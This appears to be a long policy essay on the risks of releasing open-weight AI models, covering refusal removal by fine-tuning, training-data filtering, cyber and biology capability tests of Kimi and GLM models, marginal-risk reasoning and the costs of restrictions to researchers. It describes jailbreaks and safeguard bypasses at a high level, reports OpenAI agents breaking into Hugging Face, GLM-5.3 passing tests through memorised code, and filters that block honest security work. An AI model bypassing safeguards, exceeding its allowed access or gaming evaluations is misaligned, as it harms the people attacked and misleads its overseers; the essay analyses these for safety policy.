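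The result also depends on the imagined attacker. Zhang argues that developers should say in advance whom they are testing against, including the attacker's skill, money and time. We can learn a good deal from OpenAI's test about a criminal group with a million dollars, but less about a government that could spend a hundred times as much.

Despite these limits, an open-weight developer has good reason to run this kind of test, because it can foresee that somebody will retrain the model, and publication is its last chance to act on the results. A university group releasing a small model can't spend a million dollars on such a test and shouldn't be expected to. But any developer that relies on a model's refusals to justify publishing it should find out what the model can do without them.

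### Which safeguards survive release

Some safeguards only work for whoever runs the model. Others are in the weights, and they differ in how hard they are to undo.

| Safeguard | On a service the developer runs | Once other people have the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on inputs and outputs | Block many harmful requests; the developer can repair them when someone gets past | Anyone running the model can leave them out |
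| Monitoring and account bans | Catch some misuse after it has begun | The developer sees no activity and has no accounts to ban |
| Withdrawal or replacement | Can apply to every user at once | Existing copies keep working |
| Trained refusals | Some prompts get past them; the developer can retrain the model | Modifiers can remove them |
| Leaving dangerous material out of training | The model lacks the knowledge unless a user supplies it | The same, until a modifier retrains the model on enough suitable material |

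*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model. After outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done the same with the open-weight gpt-oss, whose larger version people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

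A host that runs an open-weight model can add filters and ban customers. This gives the host some of the control that the developer gave up by releasing the weights, but a banned customer can download the weights or find a less careful host.

CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal from the US military academy at West Point, described the first results of a test by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, which found almost no safeguards left in open-weight models whose trained refusals had been removed. Refusals can still deter casual users, who may not know that altered versions exist, but developers that publish weights should not rely on them for more than that.

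### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Someone who removes a model's refusals gets access to whatever knowledge it already contains. If the model was never trained on the dangerous material, that person has to train it on the material, which takes more work.

O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and other institutions trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), some of them on data without documents related to biological weapons. Their simplest filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list, which took out about 8% of the main training data. A more careful version had a small language model check the flagged documents in the data for the final stage of training, so that fewer harmless ones were lost. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the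 researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities.

They then attacked the models by retraining them on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subjects. The filtered models still did poorly on the biology questions after 10,000 steps, or small updates to the weights. Modifiers had undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer.

The filtering also remained effective after harmless retraining. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text, the filtered ones learned no more about weapons-related biology, while a leading alternative safeguard quickly stopped working. An honest modifier, like the software firm in the furniture example, could accidentally weaken an ordinary safeguard by training the model on business letters.

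O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the protection has limits. The 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two chips, so someone able to run the attack could probably keep going. Finding good training material may be the greater obstacle. Creating WMDP's relatively harmless questions and documents cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material might be harder to put together. It is also uncertain how well the results apply to larger models, since the test models had 6.9 billion parameters, about 1/400 as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

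Users can also supply information that was left out of the training data. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models could use it to answer questions. A further safeguard made this harder, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and supplied text. But someone who already has the passage can read it without a model, so the model may not add much.

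Filtering training data seems to remove detailed knowledge better than it removes attitudes. Other researchers have filtered out toxic text without reliably making models harder to turn toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because being abusive takes no precise knowledge, whereas working with a dangerous virus does. If they are right, EleutherAI could not have prevented GPT-4chan by training GPT-J on politer text.

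How much data a developer removes also matters. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out some hazardous material and cut several other biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model with similar general abilities whose biology data had not been reduced this way. The two did about equally well in biology, so the halving had little measurable effect, perhaps because a model can learn most of the same material from half as many textbooks.

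### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking is a harder case than biology because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro but wanted to keep the model's general coding skills. The company said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. That aim still allows an open-weight model to become much better at hacking, as long as another model is better still.

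K3.1 Pro did become much better at hacking. Moonshot's internal test required models to find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, scored 33%, while the unrestricted version of K3.1 Pro scored 90.5% and the published version 81%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The precautions reduced the gain from 57.5 points to 48, or by about a sixth.

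The removal still had some effect. If the score is the share of tasks completed, the published model failed 19% of the time, about twice the unrestricted version's 9.5%. The higher failure rate may not hinder an attacker much if they can try repeatedly.

The timing of the removal may be part of the explanation. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot removed the material from two later stages, the middle of training and the reinforcement learning in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, writes that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, the new model's base still contained anything it had learned about security. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered their data from the beginning.

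But an earlier start might not have been enough. A programmer who understands how software handles memory can use that knowledge to write safer code or to break someone else's. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit dangerous abilities so closely tied to useful ones. Moonshot's scores also describe the model before anyone modifies it, so they don't measure how easily someone could retrain it on the missing material.

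Developers could also train a model so that dangerous knowledge collects in a separate part of the weights, which they could remove before publishing. Anthropic and the software consultancy AE Studio have researched this kind of modular training. If it worked for hacking, one training run could produce a full version for vetted security teams and a reduced version for everyone else. But if much of hacking is just good programming, much of the ability couldn't be separated out and would remain after the removal, as it did after Moonshot's filtering. Developers would also need to test how quickly someone could train the removed knowledge back into the reduced version.

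### GLM-5.2

A model can also help attackers without anyone altering it. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model on its own servers, with the model's trained refusals intact, and reported the results in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The US government has a stake in how Chinese models compare with American ones, but CAISI describes its tests in enough detail for readers to see what the results mean.

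CAISI first sent GLM-5.2 a set of 30 hacking requests that openly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The testers then gave it 10 tasks that involved building a working attack on a known flaw in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. These tasks stated no criminal purpose, and GLM-5.2 never refused.

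So an attacker could get help just by not mentioning the crime. Training a model to do better is difficult because security researchers make the same requests for good reasons. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often than the American models that CAISI tested, but less often than the other Chinese ones.

GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI, and none of its biology tasks with possible harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI found that the model refused most malicious requests, and the wording of the tasks probably explains much of the difference. Both groups found that the model would do technical hacking work. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish its hacking test, so stricter behaviour was possible, though it also hindered legitimate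 testers.

Neither group needed to retrain GLM-5.2 to get these results, and Z.ai could have run similar tests before publishing. It may have, but CAISI notes that the company reported no results for its safeguards, and The Next Web found no published safety framework for the model. CAISI calls its findings a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tried only prompts and did not test versions with the refusals removed.

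### Closed models fail too

Keeping a model's weights private does not make the model safe. The Next Web reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a November update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found that sophisticated attackers, given ten attempts, could get past safeguards about half the time. The success rate had been falling, but slowly.

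A safeguard that looks strong in a single test can still fail against repeated attempts, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. If each attempt independently has a 6.7% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts will succeed about half the time.

Developers therefore use several layers of safeguards. If three layers each stop 80% of attacks independently, only 0.8% get past all three. But the layers are rarely independent. An attacker who disguises a request as schoolwork may get past both the model's refusals and the filter for the same reason, in which case the second layer adds little.

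Monitoring has a different weakness: it can't detect misuse until some has occurred. Suppose a scammer requests 500 messages a day and the developer notices the pattern on the fourth day. By then the scammer has at least 1,500 messages, and a ban does not take them back. The scammer can also open another account or switch to an open-weight model. Monitoring does, however, let the developer interrupt a long campaign and learn how it worked.

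Even a developer with complete custody of a model cannot fully control it. OpenAI was running its own agents when they broke into Hugging Face, and it could turn them off only after it or somebody else had noticed what they were doing.

### What a developer knew and could have stopped

Before release, every developer can run more tests, retrain the model, delay it or keep it private. After release, what a developer can learn about how the model is used, and which uses it can stop, depends on the kind of release it chose.

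A developer that publishes a model's weights can expect people to remove its refusals. With enough money for testing, the developer can also find out roughly what the model could do without them. It can't know who will modify the model or what tools they will have in two years. Since it can stop almost nothing they do, it should decide whether to publish as if the refusals did not exist. OpenAI came close to this with gpt-oss. Moonshot knew from its own test that K3.1 Pro was far better at hacking than K3, and it took a real but modest precaution. Z.ai had less excuse for being surprised by CAISI's findings, because the testers only had to ask the model.

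An open-weight developer can also get outside help before deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the hacking tests that the British and American institutes ran on the model while the weights were still unpublished. A developer that learns of a serious danger at this stage can still withhold the weights, whereas after publication it can only apply the lesson to its next model.

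The developer of a public hosted service can expect some users to get past its safeguards, though it can't predict every method. It usually can't prevent the first successful misuse of a new kind, but it can often prevent repeats once it has seen the pattern or received a report, so its responsibility grows as it learns. A developer that vets its customers knows more about them from the start, though an approved customer can still lie or lose control of an account. When a developer uses a model only internally, it is also the user, so it can't blame anyone else for failing to watch what the model does.

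Closed developers thus have more opportunities both to prevent harm and to be at fault. A company that publishes a weak model after careful testing may deserve less blame for later misuse than one that keeps control of a powerful model and ignores warnings from its monitoring.

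## How much risk one more release adds

OpenAI published gpt-oss partly because it had concluded that the release would add little to existing risks. That is a claim about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. Total risk includes risk from every source. Suppose criminals would break into 1,000 company networks next year if a developer kept its new model private, and 1,030 if it published the weights. The total would be 1,030 break-ins, and the marginal risk of publishing would be 30. Criminals might well use the new model in 400 of the break-ins, but they would have managed most of those with other tools.

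Counting the crimes in which a model was used can greatly overstate how many its release added. The count should be compared with the number that would have happened without the release, which nobody can observe.

### Six steps for estimating added risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a six-step method for estimating how much risk releasing an open-weight model adds, based on how computer security specialists analyse threats. Several of them worked at organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI. They tested the method on two kinds of misuse, finding software flaws automatically and making fake sexual images of real people.

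1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. The people looking for software flaws range from lone hackers to governments. Those making the images are mostly individuals or online groups, and their victims are public figures or people they know.
2. Establish the existing risk. Hackers have long had "fuzzing" tools, which feed a program odd inputs until something breaks, and free attack kits such as Metasploit. People were making fake sexual images with Photoshop long before generative AI, and a bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them by 2020.
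3. Look at existing defences. Companies protect their systems in layers, so that one flaw does not expose everything, and pay outsiders who report flaws. Social media platforms can take down fake images, but the software for making them runs on ordinary computers and has spread widely.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used one to find software flaws automatically. There was plenty of evidence for the images. People were fine-tuning open models to depict a particular person, and once somebody shared such a model, others could use it without any skill.
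5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk. Defenders were already using language models to improve fuzzing. Recalling image models that could run on a phone was hopeless, though authorities could still act against models made specifically for abuse and against people who distributed the images.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis of software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

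Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open-weight models added little risk with software flaws but considerable risk with fake images. A developer can't recall the weights in either case, so that fact alone isn't enough to judge how much harm a release adds.

They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. On their own, those six studies did not show that open models had increased the risk, though this did not make them wrong. Researchers sometimes disagreed because they had examined different steps. One group might show that a model gives accurate information about dangerous viruses, and another that the same information is on the internet, and both could be right.

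Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework has no method for weighing added risk against the benefits of release, and that it covers only dangers somebody has already thought of.

### What NTIA concluded in 2024

The US government applied similar reasoning in NTIA's July 2024 report. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from comparable closed models, the risk from other technology such as search engines, and the risk from open-weight models already in circulation. NTIA wanted to avoid stricter rules for open models than for other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits.

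NTIA concluded that the evidence was too weak to show either that restrictions on open-weight models were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government watch for growing risks and prepare to act, partly by measuring how long open models took to match the abilities of closed ones. It wrote that no model at the time, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than people could get from public sources.

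NTIA recognised that waiting for proof that a model is dangerous may mean finding out too late to withdraw the weights, because researchers mostly study models that developers have already released. It also warned that it is not wise to distribute an unsafe system just because equally unsafe ones already exist.

### How far open models trail closed ones

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published the kind of measurement NTIA had wanted. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones.

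The first part of the study used 70 tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as breaking into a website or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen were suitable for someone technical with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

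The second part tested whether a model could carry out a whole attack. AISI's experts built a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over required 32 steps in sequence, which they estimated would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best at hacking even when new.

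AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. V4-Pro's result on the simulated network suggests that this range slightly understates that model's lag. CAISI, the American institute, also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6.

The open models were also much cheaper at their developers' advertised prices:

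| Models compared | One attempt at the simulated network (100 million tokens) | One narrow task, among those both models always solved |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 | $46 and $85 | $6.12 and $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 | $1.19 and $85 | $0.28 and $12.50 |

An attacker could make about 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts help if the model fails by chance, but not if it gets stuck at the same step every time.

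AISI acknowledged several limits of the study. The simulated networks had no staff or software trying to stop the intruder, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI tested fewer networks than narrow tasks, so it treated the network results as weaker evidence. It could not tell whether a model that stalled lacked hacking skill or just the ability to follow a long plan through. It had not tuned its software to get the most out of the open models, so it had probably underestimated them slightly. The study covered only hacking, so the lag in biology could be quite different.

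AISI also cautioned that the result was not a prediction of how soon open models would match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that had made unusually large gains in April.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July and found that it reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate were 10%, an attacker would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten more attempts. But with only ten attempts tested, the true rate could also plausibly be under 1% or over 40%.

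Kimi K3 was weaker at turning known flaws into working attacks. The institutes tested this with ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, with credit for partial progress. But Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the strongest closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

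The testers switched off the outer safeguards that ordinary customers face so that they could measure the closed models' full ability. The comparison therefore shows how far Kimi K3 was behind those models in ability, but it may understate how much Kimi K3's release added to what criminals could use.

GLM-5.3 followed in August. Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company held back the weights for two weeks of safety testing. In September Anthropic published its own tests of the model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) argued in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview were now available to anyone.

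On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be due to chance. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in a harder test of Anthropic's own, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of 100 tasks. Mythos did so in 6%, and Kimi K3 in none.

Anthropic's researchers also worked with the model to look for unreported flaws. In one session it found several in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious web page. In another experiment, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws into a working attack. This took eight hours of the model's time and 20 minutes of a person's attention, and cost $20.40.

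GLM-5.3's safeguards did little to prevent this. Simple techniques got past them 64% to 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulations, but the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, though they added that defenders could benefit too.

### Criticism of Anthropic's report

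Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* noted that the company was preparing to go public, and speculated that closed developers were turning against open weights because they were losing customers to cheaper models. This is a good reason to look for other evidence of GLM-5.3's hacking abilities. CAISI had tested the model twelve days earlier and called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

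Tom's Hardware also argued that running the model was too expensive for an "everyday bedroom hacker", but it probably overestimated the cost. Its figure of $8,422 for generating 100 million tokens, before the cost of removing the refusals, assumes that the attacker rents eight chips for their sole use for eleven and a half days and produces one token after another. A commercial host runs many customers' requests at once, which is a large part of why AISI could price a 100-million-token run of GLM-5.2 at $46. A host might notice the attack, but a criminal can choose a careless host. Removing the refusals cost Anthropic an estimated $4,400 for the Flash version, but only one person has to pay for this, because that person can share the result. Even $8,422 would be little to a gang that expects a large ransom.

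The security firm Irregular raised a different doubt, about what such tests measure. It planted flaws in open-source programs and had GLM-5.3 look for them. Code that the model had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful attempts that Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A model that has memorised the original program can use it to detect what has changed, but this will not help it find a flaw that was there from the start. Scores on such tests may therefore exaggerate how good a model is at discovering new flaws. The doubt applies less to the previously unreported flaws that Anthropic's researchers found with the model's help. Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen realistic attack scenarios. The model completed three at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open-weight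 model.

Hackers also had other options. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted that, without such models, researchers could already find many of the flaws Mythos was finding. Kapoor and colleagues' second step covers these alternatives, which matter most for skilled attackers. A government's hacking unit probably gained little from GLM-5.3, but a small group that had never been able to build a browser attack may have gained a lot.

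These tests undermine the 2024 judgement that open-weight models add little risk in this area. That judgement depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools, and their lead had shrunk to about four months. None of the tests counted real break-ins, so they do not show how much harm GLM-5.3 added.

### When the baseline keeps moving

Moonshot aimed not to extend the frontier of hacking ability with Kimi K3.1 Pro. This is a marginal-risk standard, and GLM-5.3 had already made it easier to meet. Critics object that each release shifts the baseline people use to judge the next one.

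Small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that criminals who use AI are expected to do $100 million of damage a year. Ten developers then release models one after another, and each release raises the expected damage by 5% from its level just before that release. The first adds $5 million. After the tenth, the expected damage is $100 million × 1.05¹⁰, or about $163 million. A government that blocked only releases adding more than 10% would have blocked none of them. The tenth developer could truthfully say that its model added only 5%, which by then would be about $7.8 million.

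Defenders of the marginal approach can reply that it measures what each decision changes. If the tenth developer keeps its model private, it prevents $7.8 million of damage, not the full $63 million, because the other nine models are still available. Blaming that developer for the whole increase would be unfair, and blocking its release would deprive honest users of the model without undoing the other nine releases.

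The baseline also includes improvements in defence. If defenders responded to each release by cutting expected damage by 5%, the damage after ten releases would be about $98 million, slightly less than at the start.

The reply works for a single decision but not for a policy that covers all ten. Suppose two developers finish equally dangerous models in the same week. Each can say that its own release adds no risk because the other is about to publish. If both act on this reasoning, the public faces a danger for which neither accepts responsibility. Both are using the excuse Thompson rejected, that someone else would have done it anyway.

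A government could instead measure the combined increase from a fixed date. In the example, a limit of 10% a year would stop the second release, since two increases of 5% compound to 10.25%. But this would be hard on the second developer, whose model is no worse than the first, and it would reward whoever published earliest. Using both measurements seems better. The increase over the last release shows what blocking one model would achieve, and the increase since a fixed date shows whether the rules, or the defences, need to change for everybody.

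In the summer of 2026, the best open-weight result on the simulated network rose from step 11 to step 17 in a month, and a month later an open model was building complete browser attacks. Greater ability doesn't necessarily mean more damage, but these gains were sizable, and a regulator watching only for one dramatic release could have missed how quickly they were adding up.

### Software flaws can be patched

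Whether those gains lead to more damage depends on who makes better use of them. Attackers have an advantage because they need only one usable flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. But defenders can fix a flaw once and send the repair to everyone. As NTIA pointed out, a model that is good at finding flaws for an attack can also find them for repair.

Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview to try to give defenders a head start. Its partners found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues, and had about four months before GLM-5.3 appeared. A lead of that length is useful for software because a programmer can often write a patch in days.

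But finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until people install the patch, and publishing a patch can show attackers where the flaw was. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 companies use a faulty program, and every ten days half of those still unprotected install the patch. Criminals who need 30 days to build an attack will find 125 companies still exposed, but if a model lets them build it in one day, they will find about 933. GLM-5.3-Flash needed eight hours for its attack on known flaws. It had public information about at least one of them, as a criminal would after a patch came out.

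Wide access therefore probably helps organisations that update their software quickly and hurts those that don't. Anthropic's researchers also found flaws in wireless drivers and the software of network devices, which people often don't update for years. Open weights let a small software project check its own code without permission, even if a company hasn't chosen it as a partner, but criminals get the model on the same day. For software, restricting access for a period before wide release seems to favour defenders more than immediate release does, as long as they use the time to install patches as well as find flaws.

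### Biological threats

Protecting people against a new disease takes longer than patching software. Scientists have to develop and test a vaccine, which then has to be manufactured and delivered to billions of people. Covid-19 vaccines arrived faster than any before them, and the first still took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome. Many countries waited much longer, and millions of people died in the meantime. Defenders usually don't know exactly what they are preparing for, and even if they did, a lead of four to seven months would be too short for this kind of defence.

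A biological attack is much harder to carry out than a cyberattack. Software that finds a flaw can immediately exploit it, but someone with instructions for making a virus still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. NTIA stressed these physical barriers, and Kapoor and colleagues cited two early studies in which language models were not significantly better than the internet as a source of information for an attack. Those studies tested much weaker models. By February 2026 Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help state weapons programmes.

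Releasing one more model may add little risk in biology, but a mistake there would be far harder to correct than one in software security. If a model helps hackers more than its developer expected, programmers can start repairing the affected software the same week. A vaccine against a virus made with a model's help might take years, and the model's weights would still be in circulation when it was ready. It is therefore reasonable to ask for stronger evidence of safety before publishing a model with advanced biological knowledge than before publishing one that is good at finding software flaws, even if the biological model's estimated chance of misuse is lower.

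## What restrictions cost researchers and defenders

If developers need stronger evidence of safety before they publish, some harmless models will stay private. Whether such restrictions stifle open research, as critics say, depends on the specific restriction, what work it prevents, and whether researchers could do that work another way. A rule against publishing the weights of the most capable models would prevent some experiments on those models, but it would not affect researchers who study small models or only need to send questions to a hosted one.

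### Research that needs the weights

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that a serious audit requires more than black-box access, which only lets an auditor send inputs and read outputs, because outputs alone reveal little about why a model behaves as it does or how it might fail on untried inputs. The paper distinguishes this from white-box access, which also lets the auditor examine the model's internal calculations and fine-tune it, and outside-the-box access, which means information about how the developer built and tested the model, such as its training data. Someone with the weights can calculate how small changes to an input would alter the output, which finds failures much faster than guessing.

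*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a Georgetown University study, identifies eight ways researchers use language models. Five are possible only with the model's weights, and two mostly need them. Only prompting, which means sending inputs and studying the outputs, works equally well without them. The table combines the study's categories with some other common research needs.

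| Work | Is a hosted service enough? |
|---|---|
| Asking a model questions and scoring its answers | Yes, while the developer keeps that version running |
| Fine-tuning a model for a task or field | Sometimes, with the methods and settings the developer offers |
| Studying the calculations inside a model | Rarely, because services reveal little of them |
| Extending a model's general training, compressing it, combining it with another model, or measuring how it runs on particular hardware | No |
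| Repeating an experiment on the same model years later | Only if the developer still offers that version |
| Analysing records that must not leave the building | No |
| Finding out how the training data shaped a model | No, and the weights are not enough either |

Replication is a problem even for researchers who only use prompts. Suppose a team reports that a hosted model marks essays in one dialect more harshly than in another. If the developer retires that version, nobody can check the result. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) therefore advises researchers to use an open-weight model whenever they can, and reviewers to reject papers that draw conclusions from closed models without addressing the problems this causes. Stored weights let another team rerun the experiment but not the model's training, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management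 Framework* (2026) acknowledges.

Some researchers may need access to a model's weights even if most people don't. Casper, Ezell and colleagues thought developers could give auditors white-box access through secure facilities or special interfaces, backed by legal agreements. That could work well for an established audit team, but less well for a graduate student with an unusual idea and no reputation. With an open-weight model, the student can simply download the weights.

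### How much research depends on open models

Miller and colleagues looked at well-cited papers that mentioned any of eight families of open-weight models. Of 516 papers, 242 used a model in a way that required its weights. In a separate sample of 137 papers that used closed models, researchers did almost nothing but prompt them. *Modelpedia* (2026), a catalogue of findings about models, shows a similar split in papers from a leading machine learning conference. Almost none of the findings about closed models came from intervening and measuring the effect.

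The broadest count of how often researchers use open-weight models comes from *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026), which searched 21 million scientific articles. In the first half of 2026, 44% of the papers that used a single family of language models used an open-weight one. Among papers that used several families, 87% used at least one that was open-weight. Overall, about 72% of the papers that used language models used an open-weight one.

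However, many of these researchers could have used another model. Dunivin estimates that, among papers using a single model family, 37% of those from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9% of those with no visible link to China. The choice would probably not vary so much by country if it depended mainly on needing the weights. Price, language and availability probably matter too, and Dunivin warns against reading the trend as a general turn towards open science. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), which covers half a million papers and includes image and biology models, gives better evidence of need. Scientists customised the model in 40% of the cases where they adopted an open one, but in only 18% of the cases where they adopted a closed one.

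Most of the open models in Miller and colleagues' study had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and 49 of the papers that needed weights used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. A rule that covered only the most capable models would have affected almost none of this work. It would mainly harm research on behaviour that appears only in very large models. James Landay of Stanford told Stanford HAI that outsiders cannot test new designs at the scale where new behaviour appears. Developers of closed models could also lose out, since they often adopt safety techniques that others developed on open-weight models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*.

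Landay also points out that the major advances in building modern models, including the transformer design behind today's language models, came from published research. This is a good argument for publishing methods, but other laboratories could build on those papers without anyone's trained weights.

Researchers have measured how much they use open models and roughly what they use them for, but nobody has measured how much research a given restriction prevents, because experiments that never happen don't produce papers that can be counted.

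### Nineteen days without Fable 5

A US government order abruptly restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after their release. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check in real time which users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

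The order followed a report that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same task to other models, and all of them, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic was losing sales, so it had a reason to play down the danger. But Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's findings, also wrote that the prompts supported defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). By 16 June, she and nearly 150 other security leaders had signed an open letter against the order.

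If Anthropic and Moussouris are right, the order did very little to reduce the risk from this technique, since attackers could get the same help elsewhere, as could defenders. The letter said the government had taken "the best models away from defenders", according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Defenders lost whatever Fable 5 did better than the models still on sale, though Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. The approved organisations that used Mythos 5 to find flaws in critical software probably lost more. Nobody has published a count of the repairs the order delayed.

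Customers could go back to older models, including Anthropic's own, but many also started looking for alternatives that a government could not switch off. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back* that businesses, especially in Europe, now saw a need for fallbacks, and that more American companies were talking about open models. The most capable open models were Chinese. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*, Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and cited the order as evidence that customers could not rely on American models.

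The order also had an effect that outlasted it. Before Fable 5 came back, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The company admitted that the filter would also block more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many in its announcement.

### Why safeguards block honest work

Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block requests that look slightly suspicious, even when it knows they are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin. An attacker who gets slightly past the filter should then still reach only harmless material. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch and said it knew this would frustrate users.

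Even an accurate filter blocks mostly honest people when criminals are rare. Suppose a service gets a million requests about computer security, of which 1,000 come from criminals. A filter that blocks 99% of the criminal requests and 2% of the others will block 990 criminal requests and 19,980 honest ones, so more than 95% of the requests it blocks are honest. The filter may still be worthwhile if one successful attack does more damage than blocking thousands of honest requests, but the people it blocks will include many who work on preventing attacks.

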